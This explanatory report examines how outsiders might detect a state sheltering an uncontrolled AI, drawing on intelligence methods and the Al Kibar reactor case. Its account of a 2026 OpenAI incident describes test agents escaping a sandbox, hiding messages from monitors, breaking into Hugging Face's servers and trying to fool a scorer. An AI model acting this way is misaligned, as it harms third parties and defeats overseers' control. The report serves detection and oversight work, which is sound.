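# Observable signs that a state may be sheltering an uncontrolled AI system

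## What an uncontrolled AI is and what sheltering one would mean

An uncontrolled AI is an AI system that keeps running and acting after its developer or lawful operator can no longer direct it or shut it down. A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it takes AI chips (specialized processors), electricity, and money to pay for both. An uncontrolled AI on its own would have to rent, earn or steal these while its developer and the authorities searched for it. A government could supply them instead, presumably in return for the system's help. A host state is a state that knowingly gives an uncontrolled AI hardware, money, cover or protection. Detecting a host state from outside is largely a matter of intelligence work, and the closest precedents are covert weapons programs.

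The broader phrase "loss of control" has no settled meaning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses it for a hypothetical condition in which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what a system does. The paper also cites a US Senate bill of September 2025 with a much looser definition, which covers any system that operates beyond its intended scope or pursues goals its designers did not intend. AI systems have met the bill's definition many times. The definition of an uncontrolled AI follows the paper's stricter one.

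The word "knowingly" also matters because an uncontrolled AI could run for some time in a country whose government was trying to stop it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut power to an escaped system fast enough. Officials might not find the hardware, on-site backup generators might keep it running, and if private firms did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court to get it shut down. An AI's continued operation in a country is therefore weak evidence that the government approves. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most wanted against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. A host state could protect such a system by keeping its hardware running even after outsiders had found it.

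### Three activities that resemble sheltering

A look-alike is any other activity, innocent or not, that produces the same evidence as sheltering. The most common is a state's own AI program. Governments buy chips, build data centers and keep some of the work secret for ordinary military reasons. The systems they build are controlled, because their engineers can stop, retrain or delete them.

A stolen model is harder to separate. Suppose a state's spies copy the weights of a US company's model and run them at home. Read literally, the definition of an uncontrolled AI would cover this, since the developer can no longer shut that copy down. It does not count as sheltering, because the thief is in charge of the copy and gives it orders. A host state would be bargaining with the system, or relying on it, without being able to direct it. (The host could probably still cut the power, at least early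 on, so the line is not perfectly sharp.)

The third look-alike is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) running inside a state agency. Such use is ordinary. When the American company Hugging Face had to analyze a cyberattack in July 2026, it ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines because the commercial American models it tried first refused to process the attack data. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, reads the episode as a warning against sorting models into good and bad by country of origin. The episode also shows why an intelligence service would want a capable model on private hardware, which keeps sensitive data in-house.

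These categories can turn into one another. A state could lose control of its own model, or of a stolen one, and decide to keep supplying it. The building and the chips would stay the same. Sheltering differs from similar-looking cases in who can direct the system, which is a fact about what happens inside the facility.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented loss of control so far began as a routine test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never meant to release. They ran as agents, meaning they took long sequences of actions with software tools and without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had switched off the usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability, and it relied on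 a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet, to contain them. The sandbox had one deliberate opening, an internal server called Artifactory from which agents could fetch software packages.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving files on the server in May as notes to one another, and by May 26 some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down. Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights. The responders then took the server offline, patched it, and let cyber testing resume on July 7.

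By the next day agents had rebuilt their message board, this time by writing messages into the names of directories. On July 9 one of them reached the internet through another flaw. On July 10 an agent found 14 login credentials for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, and posted them for the others. On July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset file designed to make Hugging Face's servers return their own secret keys when they processed it. Agents were soon running commands on those servers. They went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

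OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done between July 7 and July 13. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described an attempt to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both explanations concern a test score, and neither involves a search for new hardware or a protector.

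Hugging Face was the first to notice the compromise, when its automated monitoring correlated several odd signals, and it went public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous agent system ran from end to end. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events but still could not identify the model. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. The model mainly responsible was instead an unreleased prototype acting on nobody's orders inside a developer's own test.

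OpenAI did not know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on its own network led OpenAI to investigate. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the same third-party account and the name of OpenAI's server. The match established the source of the attack nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI announced the finding on July 21.

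Attribution took nine days under very favorable conditions. Two companies held separate records of the same events, both wanted an answer, and they compared what they had. If a state were sheltering the system, that state would hold the second set of records. The staff who saw the June 27 warning correctly identified its source but misjudged what it meant. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

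Control lapsed in this case, but the models were not an uncontrolled AI in the strict sense, because OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all use of the prototype's model family and locked away the weights, and it closed one remaining version on July 29. No state was sheltering the models. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, makes a similar distinction, treating break-ins and break-outs by AI systems as having happened and full escape as still hypothetical.

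Lesser failures are common. METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *The Fugitive Model*, a Global Drafts commentary, retells a case from outside the United States, in which Alibaba researchers reported that a model in training had opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency. In that case too, a firewall detected the problem before the AI team knew about it.

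### A hypothesis without a known case

As of early December 2026, no confirmed or alleged case of a state sheltering an uncontrolled AI appears to be publicly known. The subject is hypothetical, and people reason about it by analogy. Global Drafts compares possible "compute havens" to the way states once granted legal personhood to corporations, and adds that no state has yet moved in this direction. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) starts from an old problem in nuclear strategy, in which a third party sets off a war between two nuclear powers for its own benefit. The nearest policy literature concerns systems that persist without any host. According to Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026), *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington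 think tank, argues that the next big risk is agents that never stop.

What each side might gain from the arrangement determines the traces it would leave. The AI would get chips, power and a place beyond the reach of foreign courts, so the host would have to import hardware, find or build somewhere to put it, and supply electricity. In return, the AI would break into foreign networks, do weapons research and perhaps earn income for the state. Outsiders might then see abilities that the country's known institutions do not explain, or money with no obvious origin. People would have to install and maintain the machines, and some of them might reveal the arrangement. Unless the system worked in complete isolation, its traffic would cross networks that others can monitor.

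### How outsiders collect evidence

Intelligence agencies sort information by how they get it. Imagery intelligence comes from pictures taken by satellites or aircraft in visible light, infrared or radar. It can show a building going up, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not what software is running inside. Private companies now sell pictures good enough for journalists and researchers to do some of this work.

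Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Governments collect most of it, although network operators and security firms also see much traffic in the course of business. Encryption often hides the content of a message, but analysts can still learn from who is communicating with whom, when and how much.

Human intelligence comes from people such as recruited agents, defectors, and engineers who quit. It is the most valuable kind of evidence here because a person inside the facility is most likely to know whether the government directs the system or defers to it. But it is also easy to fake, and sincere sources can be wrong.

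Much other information is available to anyone willing to search for it, including customs data, company registers, procurement notices and job advertisements. Banks report suspicious payments to financial authorities. Victims of cyberattacks keep logs, and the two companies used such logs to solve the July case.

### Signs, base rates and likelihood ratios

In this report, a sign is something outsiders can observe that is more likely if a state is sheltering an uncontrolled AI than if it is not. Intelligence agencies use a related method called Indications and Warning, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply to AI. They distinguish an indicator, a behavior that would in theory signal trouble, from an indication, documented evidence that the behavior has occurred. Their seven indicators, which include deception and unauthorized acquisition of resources, describe the AI system, and its developer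 is best placed to see them. Outsiders would mostly have to watch the state instead. For example, unexplained chip imports would be an indicator, and a shipping record of one such import would be an indication. Someone would then have to judge how strong that evidence is.

That depends on two quantities. The base rate is how common something is before considering any particular evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

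Suppose thieves try a certain car on one night in 1,000, and its alarm sounds on 90 percent of those nights. On other nights, a passing truck or a cat sets it off 2 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 2, or 45, so the alarm is strong evidence of a thief. But over 1,000 nights, the owner should expect about 20 false alarms and about one real one. An alarm raises the chance of a thief from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 23. In general, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

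A quiet alarm is also evidence. The alarm stays quiet on 10 percent of nights with a thief and 98 percent of nights without one, so a quiet night cuts the odds of a thief about tenfold. If the battery is dead, the alarm is quiet either way, so the ratio is 1 and the owner learns nothing. The lack of public reports of a host state is closer to the dead-battery case, because few people have been looking and a careful host would leave little in public view.

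The base rate of sheltering is harder to estimate than the likelihood ratio of a given sign. Incidents like METR's 44 suggest that AI systems slip their constraints fairly often, but there is no known case of any of the later steps (a lasting escape, contact with a government, a government's decision to help). Any starting figure is therefore a judgment, and two competent analysts could differ by a factor of a hundred. They should disagree less about the likelihood ratio, because it depends largely on how often other activities produce the same sign, and data centers, chip purchases and state hacking are all common enough to study.

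## How Syria's reactor at Al Kibar was detected and what was missed

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large, plain building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates River in the eastern Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor. It contained a nuclear reactor that Syria had been constructing in secret since about 2001. Few secret state projects have left as good a record of what foreign agencies knew. In April 2008, US officials explained what they had concluded before the strike and how confident they had been. In the summer of 2026, after a change of government in Damascus, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states declare their nuclear material, examined the site and found the reactor's fuel. Outsiders can now compare much of the 2007 assessment with what was there.

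Making plutonium for a bomb takes three facilities. A fuel plant shapes uranium into rods, a reactor turns a small part of that uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the used rods to extract the plutonium. The Al Kibar reactor was to use graphite to sustain the chain reaction and carbon dioxide gas to carry away the heat. A reactor of this design runs on natural uranium, so its owner can skip the difficult work of enrichment. North Korea had made plutonium for its own weapons in a similar reactor at Yongbyon. By the time of the strike, US agencies had found Syria's reactor but no fuel plant or reprocessing plant.

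### From suspicious contacts to an unidentified building

The fullest official account of the detection is the US government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), in which unnamed officials presented the evidence to reporters. The first lead came in 2001, when US agencies acquired information that pointed to cooperation between North Korean nuclear organizations and high-level Syrian officials. Analysts then reread older reports they had not fully understood and concluded that the cooperation had probably begun as early as 1997, although nobody in Washington was tracking a Syrian reactor at that time.

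By 2003, analysts judged that the contacts between North Korea and Syria were probably nuclear, mainly because of who was taking part. They thought the two countries were working together in Syria, but did not know on what or at which site. The officials listed other early evidence without saying when they had learned of it. Senior North Koreans from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001. In 2002, North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site and looking for a component of a gas-cooled reactor.

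In 2005, new reports placed a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region but still did not give its exact location or purpose. The reports gave imagery analysts an area to search. In 2005 or 2006, they found a large building in a remote spot near the river but could not tell what it was for.

The public documents from those years give less sign of North Korean help than this sequence does. *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, an analysis Crail wrote soon after the briefing, notes that the CIA's unclassified reports to Congress between 2001 and 2006 never named North Korea as a possible source of nuclear technology for Syria. The concern in the 2004 report was instead the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear official Abdul Qadeer Khan. The omission suggests that the evidence of North Korean involvement looked less clear at the time than it did in 2008. It does not show that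 the officials exaggerated, because agencies leave sensitive leads out of unclassified reports.

### Why imagery alone failed

In the only high-quality pictures that US agencies had, the building was already complete on the outside. Analysts could not see the massive electrical supply, the large ventilation equipment or, most importantly, the cooling system that they expect to see outside a reactor.

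Syria had deliberately hidden some of the signs. After finishing the main reactor hall, builders added thin curtain walls and a light false roof, which hid the hall's outline. That outline closely resembled the Yongbyon reactor's. The building stood in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor. The water tank for the cooling system was underground.

A good picture taken two or three years earlier might have raised the alarm, because the hall still had its distinctive shape then. But high-resolution satellites have to be pointed at a chosen target, and before 2005 nobody had a particular reason to choose this stretch of desert. By the time reports from human and other sources had narrowed the search, that stage of construction was over.

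Outsiders without inside information had no more success with the building. Crail reports that the IAEA studied satellite images of the site in October 2007, a month after the strike, with inconclusive results. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, had been calling the building the "Box on the Euphrates". When newspapers reported in April 2008 that the government had photographs from inside, he wrote "finally, some evidence" in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008).

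### The photographs and the cooling pipes

US agencies acquired those photographs in the spring of 2007. Dozens of them showed the inside and outside of the building at different stages of construction. One showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel before workers installed it, with a network of small pipes to protect the surrounding concrete from heat and radiation. Another showed the top of the vessel, where rows of vertical tubes would hold control rods and let operators insert fuel. The tubes formed much the same pattern as those at Yongbyon.

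The officials would not say where the pictures came from. According to press accounts, officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, copied them from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission while he was in Vienna. A vaguer but more official Israeli account, *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria* (Institute for National Security Studies, Tel Aviv, 2018), mentions Mossad operations in Europe that helped confirm the project was nuclear. It was written by David Siman-Tov and Amos Yadlin, who was head of Israeli military intelligence at the time of the strike.

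Photographs from a secret source may be forged or show a different building, so US government analysts compared them with overhead images. The windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. In one case, they traced the structure from a crawlspace beside the reactor to a wall, then to a window and a ventilation duct, and found the same duct in the satellite image. This linked the reactor vessel to the building in the desert.

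Syria then hid the wreckage under tarpaulins, did much of the clearing at night, and on October 10, 2007 blew up what was left of the building. The explosion inadvertently provided a further check on the photographs. It exposed the parts that were hardest to destroy, including the concrete reactor vessel and the thick-walled rooms for the heat exchangers, where the photographs had indicated they would be.

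The cooling system became visible from above in the same year. The reactor would have produced a lot of heat and no electricity, so nearly all of the heat had to go into water. Pipes ran up the canyon from the Euphrates to the underground tank. Pumps would have moved water from the tank through the heat exchangers, and a separate pipeline would have returned the heated water to the river. The cooling system was the most important feature that analysts had not found in earlier images, and it explained a building that otherwise had no evident use.

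The pipes also affected the timing. By early August 2007, the exteriors of the pipeline and pump house were finished, and Syria had nothing left to build that a satellite could see. The officials expected weeks or months of testing before full operation, but they had to assume the reactor could start at any time. Israel attacked about a month later.

### How analysts tested other explanations

Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, described the analysis in a speech that Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) reproduces at length. Early on, his analysts set out the competing explanations and listed the evidence inconsistent with each. They preferred the explanation that was hardest to refute. Counting inconsistencies guards against the common mistake of collecting facts that fit a favorite theory without noticing that they fit its rivals equally well. For example, a big building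 in the desert is about equally likely under each explanation, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The pipes alone could not rule out a conventional power plant, which also needs cooling water. But the site had no transmission lines or switching equipment, which any power plant needs, and no fuel tanks or turbines, which an oil-fired plant needs. The lack of power lines also counted against a civilian nuclear power station.

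No pipes led from the site to fields or towns, as they would have if the pipes from the river were for water treatment or irrigation. After the strike, Syria put up a light metal building over the ruins and began preparing a pipeline to connect the site's pumps to a real water-treatment plant a few kilometers away. The US officials took this as an attempt to create a cover story. If the pipeline had existed a year earlier, the water explanation would have been much harder to dismiss.

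A research reactor was the hardest alternative to rule out, since it too would have had a vessel, control rods and cooling but no power lines. The officials said the reactor was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. Crail noticed that they were less specific on this point than on others.

In an interview reported by the AP (2008), Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, called the site an unused military facility and asked whether anyone would leave a nuclear plant in the open desert without anti-aircraft guns. A government would normally defend a nuclear plant, but air defences around a secret one would draw attention to it, so their absence is only weak evidence that the site was not a reactor. The interior photographs are also very hard to reconcile with Assad's description.

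The analysts then considered whether the reactor, built with North Korean help, was for Syria or for North Korea, which had promised to shut down Yongbyon and might have been building a hidden replacement abroad. Hayden says that they worked hard on the second possibility. They concluded that the reactor was for Syria and that North Korea was helping for money. Little of their reasoning is public, so outsiders cannot judge this conclusion as they can the reasons for ruling out a power plant.

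### How much confidence each judgment carried

The intelligence agencies gave President George W. Bush four conclusions. They believed all four, but the evidence was much stronger for some than for others, as an official explained when reporters pressed him at the US government briefing.

| Judgment | Confidence | Main support or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched overhead images |
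| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear matters | High | About a decade of contacts, visits and purchases |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium before the strike, higher afterwards | Resemblance to Yongbyon, a suspected cargo in 2006, and a North Korean delegation that came after the strike |
| The reactor was for a weapons program | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of reprocessing or weapons design |

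The last line confused the reporters, and one asked whether the government had told Israel that it had low confidence that the reactor was for weapons. The official replied that the label described the amount of evidence, not the strength of belief. The analysts could think of no other use for the plutonium, and they doubted that Syria would accept the cost and political risk for anything less than a weapon. That argument is reasonable, but it works by elimination, since nobody had found a bomb design or a plant to extract the plutonium.

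Reporters also asked where the fuel would come from, and the officials had nothing they could share. The lack of a known fuel source or reprocessing plant was a fair objection in 2008. How much it should have counted depended on whether US agencies would have noticed a fuel plant or a reprocessing plant if Syria had one. If they would not have, the failure to find one was not evidence that none existed.

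### Would the CIA have found it anyway?

Hayden acknowledged that a report from a foreign partner had first identified the building as a reactor, but said it "wouldn't have been long" before the CIA reached the same conclusion. The agency had already marked the building as suspicious, he said, and the pipes laid to the Euphrates in the spring of 2007 would have left little doubt. He said the CIA would have identified North Korea as the helper from the many reports on its ties with Syria.

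Lewis, who posted the speech, wrote that he was inherently suspicious of accounts so full of the agency's own heroism and good judgment. He specifically criticized the case for North Korea's role, which seemed to him to depend heavily on Al Kibar's resemblance to Yongbyon, itself largely a copy of older designs. (A reporter at the April briefing had made a similar point, naming Calder Hall, a British reactor from the 1950s.) Perhaps Syria had done more of the work alone than Washington assumed. Lewis did not directly dispute that the CIA would have recognized the reactor.

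There is some reason to dispute Hayden's claim. The pipes fitted a reactor, but they also fitted a conventional power plant, and only the lack of turbines and power lines counted against a power plant. The pipes and the reports about North Korea might well have persuaded the CIA that the building was probably a reactor. High confidence would have been harder to reach, because only the photographs showed any of a reactor core. If the CIA had begun to suspect a reactor when the pipes appeared in the spring, it would also have had only until about August to become sure. The CIA did have the photographs, so the claim cannot be tested.

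Lewis also asked whether a Syrian review might conclude that the North Koreans had given the project away while providing help that was available elsewhere. The order of events supports him, since almost everything US agencies knew until 2005 came from watching North Koreans. Without the North Korean contacts, the agencies would have had little reason to search the Deir ez-Zor desert.

### Was it an Israeli intelligence failure?

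Israel did not officially admit the strike until 2018. When it did, some of the Israeli press and a passage in a state comptroller's report criticized the intelligence services for taking so long to find a reactor that had been under construction in a neighboring country for about six years.

Yadlin and Siman-Tov accept part of this. They write that in the early 2000s the project advanced "under the radar", little information was available, and Iran's nuclear program took priority over Syria's. But they call the discovery a strategic surprise, not an intelligence failure. They would have called it a failure if Israel had learned of the reactor only after it began operating, or had found that Syria already had a complete nuclear weapons capability. By their account, a military intelligence team formed to look for nuclear programs in neighboring countries raised the possibility of a plutonium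 reactor near the Euphrates. Analysts later spotted the suspicious building and identified people who seemed to be running the project.

Their test is sensible in one respect, because Israel cared most about whether it still had time to act. Bombing a reactor that has been running can spread radioactive material, and every month of operation would have added plutonium. But the test doesn't account for how little time was left. The Americans estimated that the reactor could have started at any time from early August, and the decisive photographs had arrived only that spring. If the operation that produced them had failed or come half a year later, the same services using the same methods might have failed Yadlin and Siman-Tov's test. Both men, most obviously Yadlin, also had an interest in the verdict.

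The United States and Israel drew different conclusions from the information they shared. Yadlin and Siman-Tov say the Americans were cautious partly because of their recent mistakes about Iraq's weapons, and partly because Syria still needed a separation plant and a missile warhead. Israel already considered a reactor in a hostile neighboring country intolerable.

### The long wait for verification

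The strike and the secrecy around it made the IAEA's job harder. The agency said in October 2007 that it had no information about an undeclared Syrian facility and asked governments for any they had. The United States shared its evidence on April 24, 2008, by which time Syria had demolished the building and buried the debris. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, complained that the information had been withheld and that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could investigate.

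Syria allowed a single inspection of the site in 2008, at which the IAEA detected traces of natural uranium, according to *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, an opinion article in The Algemeiner. Syria then obstructed the investigation. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and referred the matter to the UN Security Council, but little followed. The Islamic State held the area from 2015 to 2017, which made inspection impossible.

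Rumors about the fuel circulated throughout this period. A Carnegie Endowment post (2013) discussed reports of a hidden uranium stock and named Marj as-Sultan as its likely location, but said there was no real new information about the material or its whereabouts. NTI, a nuclear security organization in Washington, mentioned an alleged 50,000 kilograms of natural uranium whose location was unknown. A reactor the size of Yongbyon's needs about that much for a full load, so the figure may have been a calculation rather than an observation.

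Physical evidence came slowly. In 2024, shortly before Assad fell, the IAEA took samples at three places it suspected of having supported the reactor project. In September 2025, it reported that one of them had yielded a significant number of natural uranium particles. The particles had been chemically processed, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This showed that someone had handled processed uranium there, but not how much there had been or where it had gone.

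### What inspectors found in 2026

The new Syrian government agreed in June 2025 to give inspectors unrestricted access. According to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026), the government wrote to the IAEA on July 17, 2026, about a previously undeclared site, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, went there in August. Grossi told reporters that his inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the nuclear material, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

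They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods made in Syria, and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. The confidential report that the IAEA sent to governments on September 1 listed a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store among the facilities Syria should have declared. It also confirmed the type of reactor and described cooling equipment newly excavated at Al Kibar as consistent with that type.

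Syria may not have discovered the site it declared. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed Israeli and US officials, describes a place called Site 99 that Israel had been watching for two years. Israel bombed its entrances soon after Assad's fall to keep people out. When the Trump administration raised the matter with Syrian officials, they said they had not known about any nuclear material there. Axios dates the resulting agreement between Syria and the IAEA to about three weeks before its August 10 article, within days of the July 17 letter. Site 99 is therefore probably the site Syria declared, although the IAEA has not published the declared site's location.

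If so, foreign intelligence had found the store before inspectors did but may not have known exactly what it held. A US official told Axios that the material included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. The inspectors reported finished metal, most of it already in clad rods, which is several manufacturing steps beyond yellowcake.

The discovery answers one of the questions from the 2008 briefing. Crail had reasonably pointed out that without a source of fuel it was unclear when the reactor could have started, and that Syria's known fuel production had never gone beyond laboratory scale. But Syria secretly made enough rods to load a reactor of this size, though the published accounts do not establish whether they were ready by September 2007. The failure to find a fuel plant before 2008 was therefore very weak evidence that none existed.

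The evidence on reprocessing is less settled. The IAEA linked one of the three suspected support locations to "planned reprocessing activities", according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026). This is consistent with the 2008 statement that there was no reprocessing plant near Al Kibar. It also makes a weapons purpose more likely, because a country has little reason to plan to extract plutonium from such a reactor unless it wants the plutonium. Grossi said that the reactor was almost complete and very efficient at producing material for weapons, but that intentions "cannot be judged". Even with access to the fuel and the foundations, inspectors could not fully resolve the uncertainty that had led to the low-confidence judgment of 2007.

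### Why the reactor was easier to find than its fuel

The reactor was a large fixed structure that needed a river and years of construction. It also involved foreign specialists whom several governments were already watching. Once analysts had a region to search, they could find the building, and once they had photographs, they could identify it. The fuel needed none of this after it was made. It could sit behind walls for years without power, water or visitors, and nothing about the store had to change in a way that a satellite would notice. (Unused AI chips and copies of model weights would be similarly quiet until somebody ran them.)

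The strike also removed much of the urgency, because the uranium posed no immediate threat without the reactor. The IAEA had no power to force its way into the places it suspected, and the fuel was not inspected until almost 19 years after the bombing. A change of government finally opened the site, probably combined with pressure from countries that were already watching it.

The IAEA's board removed the Syrian case from its agenda on September 9, 2026, according to *IAEA board removes Syria nuclear non-compliance item from agenda* (Jairoudieh, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. Several matters remained open. Inspectors had found no nuclear material at two other locations they visited in August but were still waiting for laboratory results, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026). Britain supported closing the file but asked for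 further updates on the origin of the uranium, which its statement to the board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), called part of "a wider story to be told".

The agency has also not settled how much North Korea contributed. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Grossi said he had no current mandate to pursue the question. It also quotes the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, as saying that the findings did not explain the full extent of the reactor and reprocessing project. As of early December 2026, no later IAEA report on Syria appears to be public.

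## How other covert weapons programs were found, missed or wrongly alleged

Al Kibar is a single case with unusually complete evidence. The table compares six other covert nuclear projects and two alleged ones that turned out not to exist. "Outsiders" includes intelligence agencies, inspectors and the public, who usually learned of a project in that order.

| Case | When work began | When outsiders knew | What decided it |
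|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections with unusual powers after the Gulf War, and a defector |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea | No nuclear work found | Suspicions in 1998, resolved in 1999 | An American team found empty tunnels |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | Intelligence tips and an exile group's announcement, then IAEA visits |
| Libya | Mid-1990s | By 2003 | Surveillance of the supplier, and cargo from the ship BBC China |
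| Iraq, 2002–03 | No active program | Alleged in 2002, disproved by 2004 | Searches after the invasion |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | Before September 2009 | Western intelligence, then a letter from Iran |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | 2009 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |
| Kangson, North Korea | Early 2000s | US agencies at an unknown date, the public in 2018 | A press report on a site US agencies already knew |

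Most of these cases involve uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. Enrichment plants can be smaller than reactors and give off much less heat, so they are harder to find from above.

### How the real programs came to light

In the 1980s Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. Iraq secretly enriched uranium elsewhere. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the inspection agreements of the time covered declared material at declared sites. Inspectors had very little power to look anywhere else. A common explanation is that the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret sites and report them.

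The agencies missed most of Iraq's program. One of its main methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for its first uranium bomb and then largely abandoned, so few analysts were looking for it. The program came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept inspectors with far wider powers. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places.

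Inspectors have still depended on tips. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA had investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Intelligence agencies wholly or mainly prompted the investigations in Iran, North Korea and Syria, while Iraq's defeat led to the investigation there. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not supply the main lead in any of the four.

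An Iranian exile group is usually credited with exposing Natanz in August 2002, although Baker sees a compelling argument that US intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. Iran disclosed Fordow itself, in a letter to the IAEA shortly before Western governments announced it. It reportedly wrote the letter only because it had learned that Western agencies knew about the plant. The agencies had found Fordow before it began operating, but Iran had been building it for at least two years.

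Libya bought its centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas) from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan. American and British agencies were already watching the network, and, as with Al Kibar, watching the supplier was largely how the buyer was found. In October 2003 they had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed centrifuge parts made in a Malaysian factory. Libya had been in secret talks with both governments since March and renounced its program in December. How much the seizure influenced that decision is disputed, but it made it hard for Libya to deny what it had been buying.

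In November 2010, North Korean officials showed a group of American visitors a uranium enrichment hall at Yongbyon, one of the most photographed nuclear sites in the world. They told one of the visitors, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that it held 2,000 centrifuges. US officials had accused North Korea of secret enrichment since 2002, but nobody outside the country had publicly identified this hall. The North Koreans had installed the centrifuges inside an existing building, so satellite images could show little new construction.

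According to The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018), another plant near Pyongyang had been enriching uranium for more than a decade, and possibly fifteen years, before the public heard of it. US intelligence knew about the site and had a name for it. Intelligence agencies could likewise know about a sheltered AI system long before the public does.

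### Kumchang-ri and the aluminum tubes

In 1998 US agencies noticed very large excavations in a mountainside at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, northwest of Yongbyon. They suspected an underground reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. After months of negotiation, and around the time of a large American pledge of food aid, North Korea let a US team inspect the site in May 1999. The team found unfinished, empty tunnels whose layout suited neither kind of plant. The visit ruled out a reactor but did not establish what the tunnels were for. North Korea digs tunnels for many military purposes, so the excavations had never been strong evidence of nuclear work.

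The Iraqi case did far more damage. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy about 60,000 high-strength aluminum alloy tubes, each 81 millimeters across and 900 millimeters long, and authorities intercepted a shipment in Jordan. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders that hold the uranium gas. They pointed to the alloy and the tight manufacturing tolerances, because a rotor has to be strong, light and precisely made, and to the high price and Iraq's efforts to hide the purchase. In October 2002 the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the US agencies, cited the tubes as central evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

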